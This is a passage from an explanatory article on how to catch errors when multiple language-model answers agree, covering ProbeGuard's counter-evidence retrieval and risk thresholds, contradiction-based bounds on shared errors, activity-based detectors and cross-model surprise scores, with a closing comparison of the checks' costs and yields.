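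Debating unanimous answers can also turn correct ones into wrong ones. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues with three samples of Llama, this happened about as often as debate corrected a wrong unanimous answer.

### Testing an answer against new evidence

A better reason to reconsider an answer is new evidence against it. *Unanimously Wrong* introduces ProbeGuard, a system that looks for such evidence. Its panel is eight samples from one model, mainly Qwen3-8B, so the results don't directly show how a panel of different models would behave. The model answers medical multiple-choice questions and explains each answer. If the eight answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds. If the answers match in the first round, the system would normally stop there.

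| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Unanimous answers wrong | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

ProbeGuard applies two checks to the unanimous answers. The first tests whether the eight explanations support one another. It is meant to catch answers for which the model made up a different justification each time. A program extracts the concluding claim from each explanation, and a second program estimates the probability that one claim follows from another. For two claims, i and j, ProbeGuard calculates this in both directions and keeps the lower number:

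mutual support = average over all pairs of min(probability that j follows from i, probability that i follows from j)

If the second claim follows from the first with probability 0.9, but the first follows from the second with probability 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. Eight explanations form 28 pairs.

This check is weak. Its AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, was 0.59 on MedQA and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro medicine, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia, and all eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. All eight explanations relied on the same assumption and ignored the hospital stay. Models with the same misconception can justify it in the same way,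 so coherent explanations are weak evidence that an answer is right.

The second check caught this mistake. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the unanimous answer, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times with the documents provided, and is told not to change its answer unless the evidence warrants it. For the stroke patient, the queries were about pneumonia caught in hospital, and the model changed to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, all eight times.

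ProbeGuard counts an answer as flipped if it is no longer the majority's choice. Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro medicine and MedMCQA, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. On MedQA, the researchers also varied what the model received:

| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to re-examine the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
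| The instruction alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The instruction and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The documents caused the flips, and a challenge alone had no effect. Other models change their answers more easily. Llama 3.1 8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers in one test, but it also changed up to 28.3% of its right ones.

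A flip is a reason to review an answer rather than automatically accept the new one. On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The flip rates imply that about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones flipped, so accepting every new answer would have corrected at most 14 errors and introduced 27. A person who reviewed all 41 flips would have found 14 errors, compared with five or six in 41 answers chosen at random. The review would still have missed the other 86 errors.

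Counting how many of the eight new answers changed gives more information than checking whether the majority flipped. That count had an AUROC of 0.64 on MedQA, and combining it with the first check raised the AUROC to 0.69.

The second check is also expensive. For a typical MedQA question, the model wrote 4,381 tokens and took 114 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost about 18 cents, more than the six-turn debate in the earlier example. Running this check on every agreed answer would therefore cost more than skipping the debates saved.

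### A threshold with a guarantee

ProbeGuard uses the combined score to decide which unanimous answers to accept. To set the threshold, the user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, such as 15%, and labels a calibration set of unanimous answers. The procedure is then:

1. Rank the labelled answers by their scores.
2. Consider 20 possible thresholds, which accept the best 5% of answers, the best 10%, and so on up to all of them.
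3. Count the errors among the answers each threshold accepts, and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 15%.
4. Use the most permissive threshold for which this probability is at most 0.00125. If there is none, accept no answers.

The limit is so small because the procedure tests 20 thresholds for unanimous answers and another 20 for answers that became unanimous in later rounds. With 40 tests, one could easily pass by luck, so the procedure allows each test a fortieth of the total 5% risk. This gives at least 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is no higher than 15%.

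On MedQA, the procedure accepted 55% of the unanimous answers on average, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong. This is a useful improvement on the 13.4% error rate among all unanimous answers, but that rate was already below the 15% limit. The procedure held back the other 45% because the calibration set, about 370 questions, was too small to establish that the full set met the limit. With 875 calibration questions, it accepted 89% of the unanimous answers. The larger calibration set also allowed it to guarantee a 10% limit, but only if it accepted just 22% of them.

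The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the later questions are independent draws from the same population. A hospital that calibrated on exam questions, then used the system on its own patients, would have no guarantee. Even when this assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average across topics, not to each topic. In emergency medicine, 26% of the unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, as were 19% of those that passed the threshold. There were only 42 such questions, but a user with enough labels would do well to calibrate risky subjects separately.

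### Finding shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues studied different models, which is closer to a mixed panel. Their 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true, and a false agreement occurred when two models both accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement, and choosing the least correlated pair could make it worse. On a set of short factual statements, both models in the least correlated pair accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the least correlated models were also less accurate.

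Measuring false agreement exactly requires labels. Gorbett and colleagues also derive a lower bound that does not, by giving each model a claim and its opposite separately. One such pair states that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, and a program can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error:

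false agreement ≥ share of claim pairs on which both models accept both claims

Suppose the models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. The contradiction check finds these six, so false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, the models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". These answers are wrong but consistent, so distinguishing them from correct answers requires labels.

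How much the check misses depends on the models. With the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, it found 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the question set. But many of these models said yes too readily, which makes contradictions common. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the check found only 30% to 78%. On three of the question sets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false, but contradictions could establish only 2% to 11%. Finding few contradictions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially for models that have learned to be consistent.

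No similar method can give a useful upper bound, because swapping the true and false labels of a claim pair turns a shared right answer into a shared wrong one without changing the models' outputs. Statistical methods that estimate error rates from agreement alone need further assumptions, usually that the models err independently. Gorbett and colleagues tested one such method on film reviews, and for 51 of 78 pairs of models, the actual false agreement exceeded the method's supposed maximum.

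A user could look for contradictions on multiple-choice questions by asking each model separately whether the agreed option is right and whether another option is right. This works only if exactly one of the two is correct, because accepting both proves nothing if both are defensible or neither is right.

### Ranking agreed answers by risk

The lower bound estimates how common shared errors are but doesn't locate the consistent ones. For that, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both models, using labelled examples of right and wrong agreement. They obtained the models' verdicts in two ways. One method compared the activity for each claim with the averages for true and false claims, and the other used logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. The AUROC for ranking agreed claims was:

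| Ranking method | Labels needed | Verdicts from averages | Verdicts from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, tested on the same question set | From that set | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector, tested on a new question set | From other sets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Lower confidence of the two verdicts | Only those used to obtain the verdicts | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On familiar question sets, with verdicts taken from averages, 31% to 48% of the tenth of claims that the detector ranked riskiest were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of agreed claims chosen at random. The gain was smaller on new sets. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, 40% of the claims ranked riskiest were shared errors, compared with 36% of those chosen at random. In 67 of 428 tests on new sets, the detector ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones, so using it on a new subject without a trial could be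 worse than choosing answers at random.

The simpler method ranks answers by the less confident of the two verdicts and doesn't require training a detector. Among the tenth of agreed claims it ranked riskiest, 23% were wrong, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Reviewing that tenth therefore found a little under a quarter of the shared errors.

Comparing the two models' internal activity added nothing. A detector that read only the better model slightly outperformed one that read both, so each model's activity already contained signs of its own mistakes. All these methods need access to the models' internals, so they can't be used on most commercial models.

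### Measuring another model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana propose a check that needs only a model's token probabilities. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a program records how probable the second model finds each token of that answer:

surprise = exp(−average log-probability per token)

For an answer of one letter, the surprise is 1 divided by the probability the second model gives that letter, so it is 2 for a probability of 0.5 and 100 for a probability of 0.01. The second model writes nothing, and with the prices and lengths from the earlier example, reading a question costs about a sixteenth as much as answering it.

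Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 questions from each set. On MMLU, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting the first model's errors, while the first model's own uncertainty had 0.59. They also compared surprise with other ways of using the second model, leaving out pairs of nearly equal accuracy:

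| Question set | Surprise | Asking whether the answer is right | Comparing with the second model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Asking the second model whether the answer was right worked little better than guessing. Having it answer independently and comparing the two answers was the best method on every set, although on MMLU the surprise score did almost as well with much less compute. A panel already has those independent answers, so the surprise score is useful there only if it can find errors that the comparison missed.

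Gorbett and Jana did not test this, because they measured surprise on all answers, not only agreed ones. It may not work well between members of the same panel. If both models chose (B) at temperature zero, (B) was also the second model's most probable option, so its surprise must be low. With four options and no probability on other tokens, it can't exceed 4. The measure responded most strongly when only the first model was wrong, and it failed when the two shared gaps in their knowledge. For Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B on TriviaQA with a passage, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. A model from outside the panel would be a better choice because it might not share the mistake, but that would also need testing.

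### Choosing between the checks

The figures in the last column come from different models and questions, so they give only a rough idea of what each check can do:

| Check | Extra cost | Labels | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | An expert's time | Needed for every answer in the sample | Only those in the sample, but it estimates the rate for all agreed answers |
| Shuffled options | One more answer per model for each new order | Not needed | Those that depend on the order |
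| Comparing explanations | Small if the explanations already exist | Needed to set a threshold | Few, with an AUROC of about 0.6 |
| Counter-evidence | More than the original answers | Needed to set a threshold | 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers flipped |
| Contradictory claims | One more judgement per model | Not needed | 30% to 78% of shared errors, after correcting for yes-saying |
| Confidence from internal activity | Small, but needs open-weight models | Needed to obtain the verdicts | Just under a quarter when people review the riskiest tenth |
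| Another model's surprise | One reading per answer | Needed to set a threshold | Unknown for agreed answers |

A random sample should come first because no other check shows how common false agreement is. If the sample shows that 1% of agreed answers are wrong and a mistake does little harm, further checks may not be worth the effort. If it shows 10%, the user can test an automatic check on the same labelled answers by counting how many of the known errors it flags. With only 20 known errors, a check that flags half could have a true detection rate between about 27% and 73%, so a useful comparison may need several hundred more labels.

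Even with an automatic check, the user should draw a random sample of all agreed answers and record its results separately. The flagged answers are the most suspicious, so their error rate would greatly overstate the rate among all agreed answers. The answers that pass also need sampling, because they contain the errors the check cannot detect.
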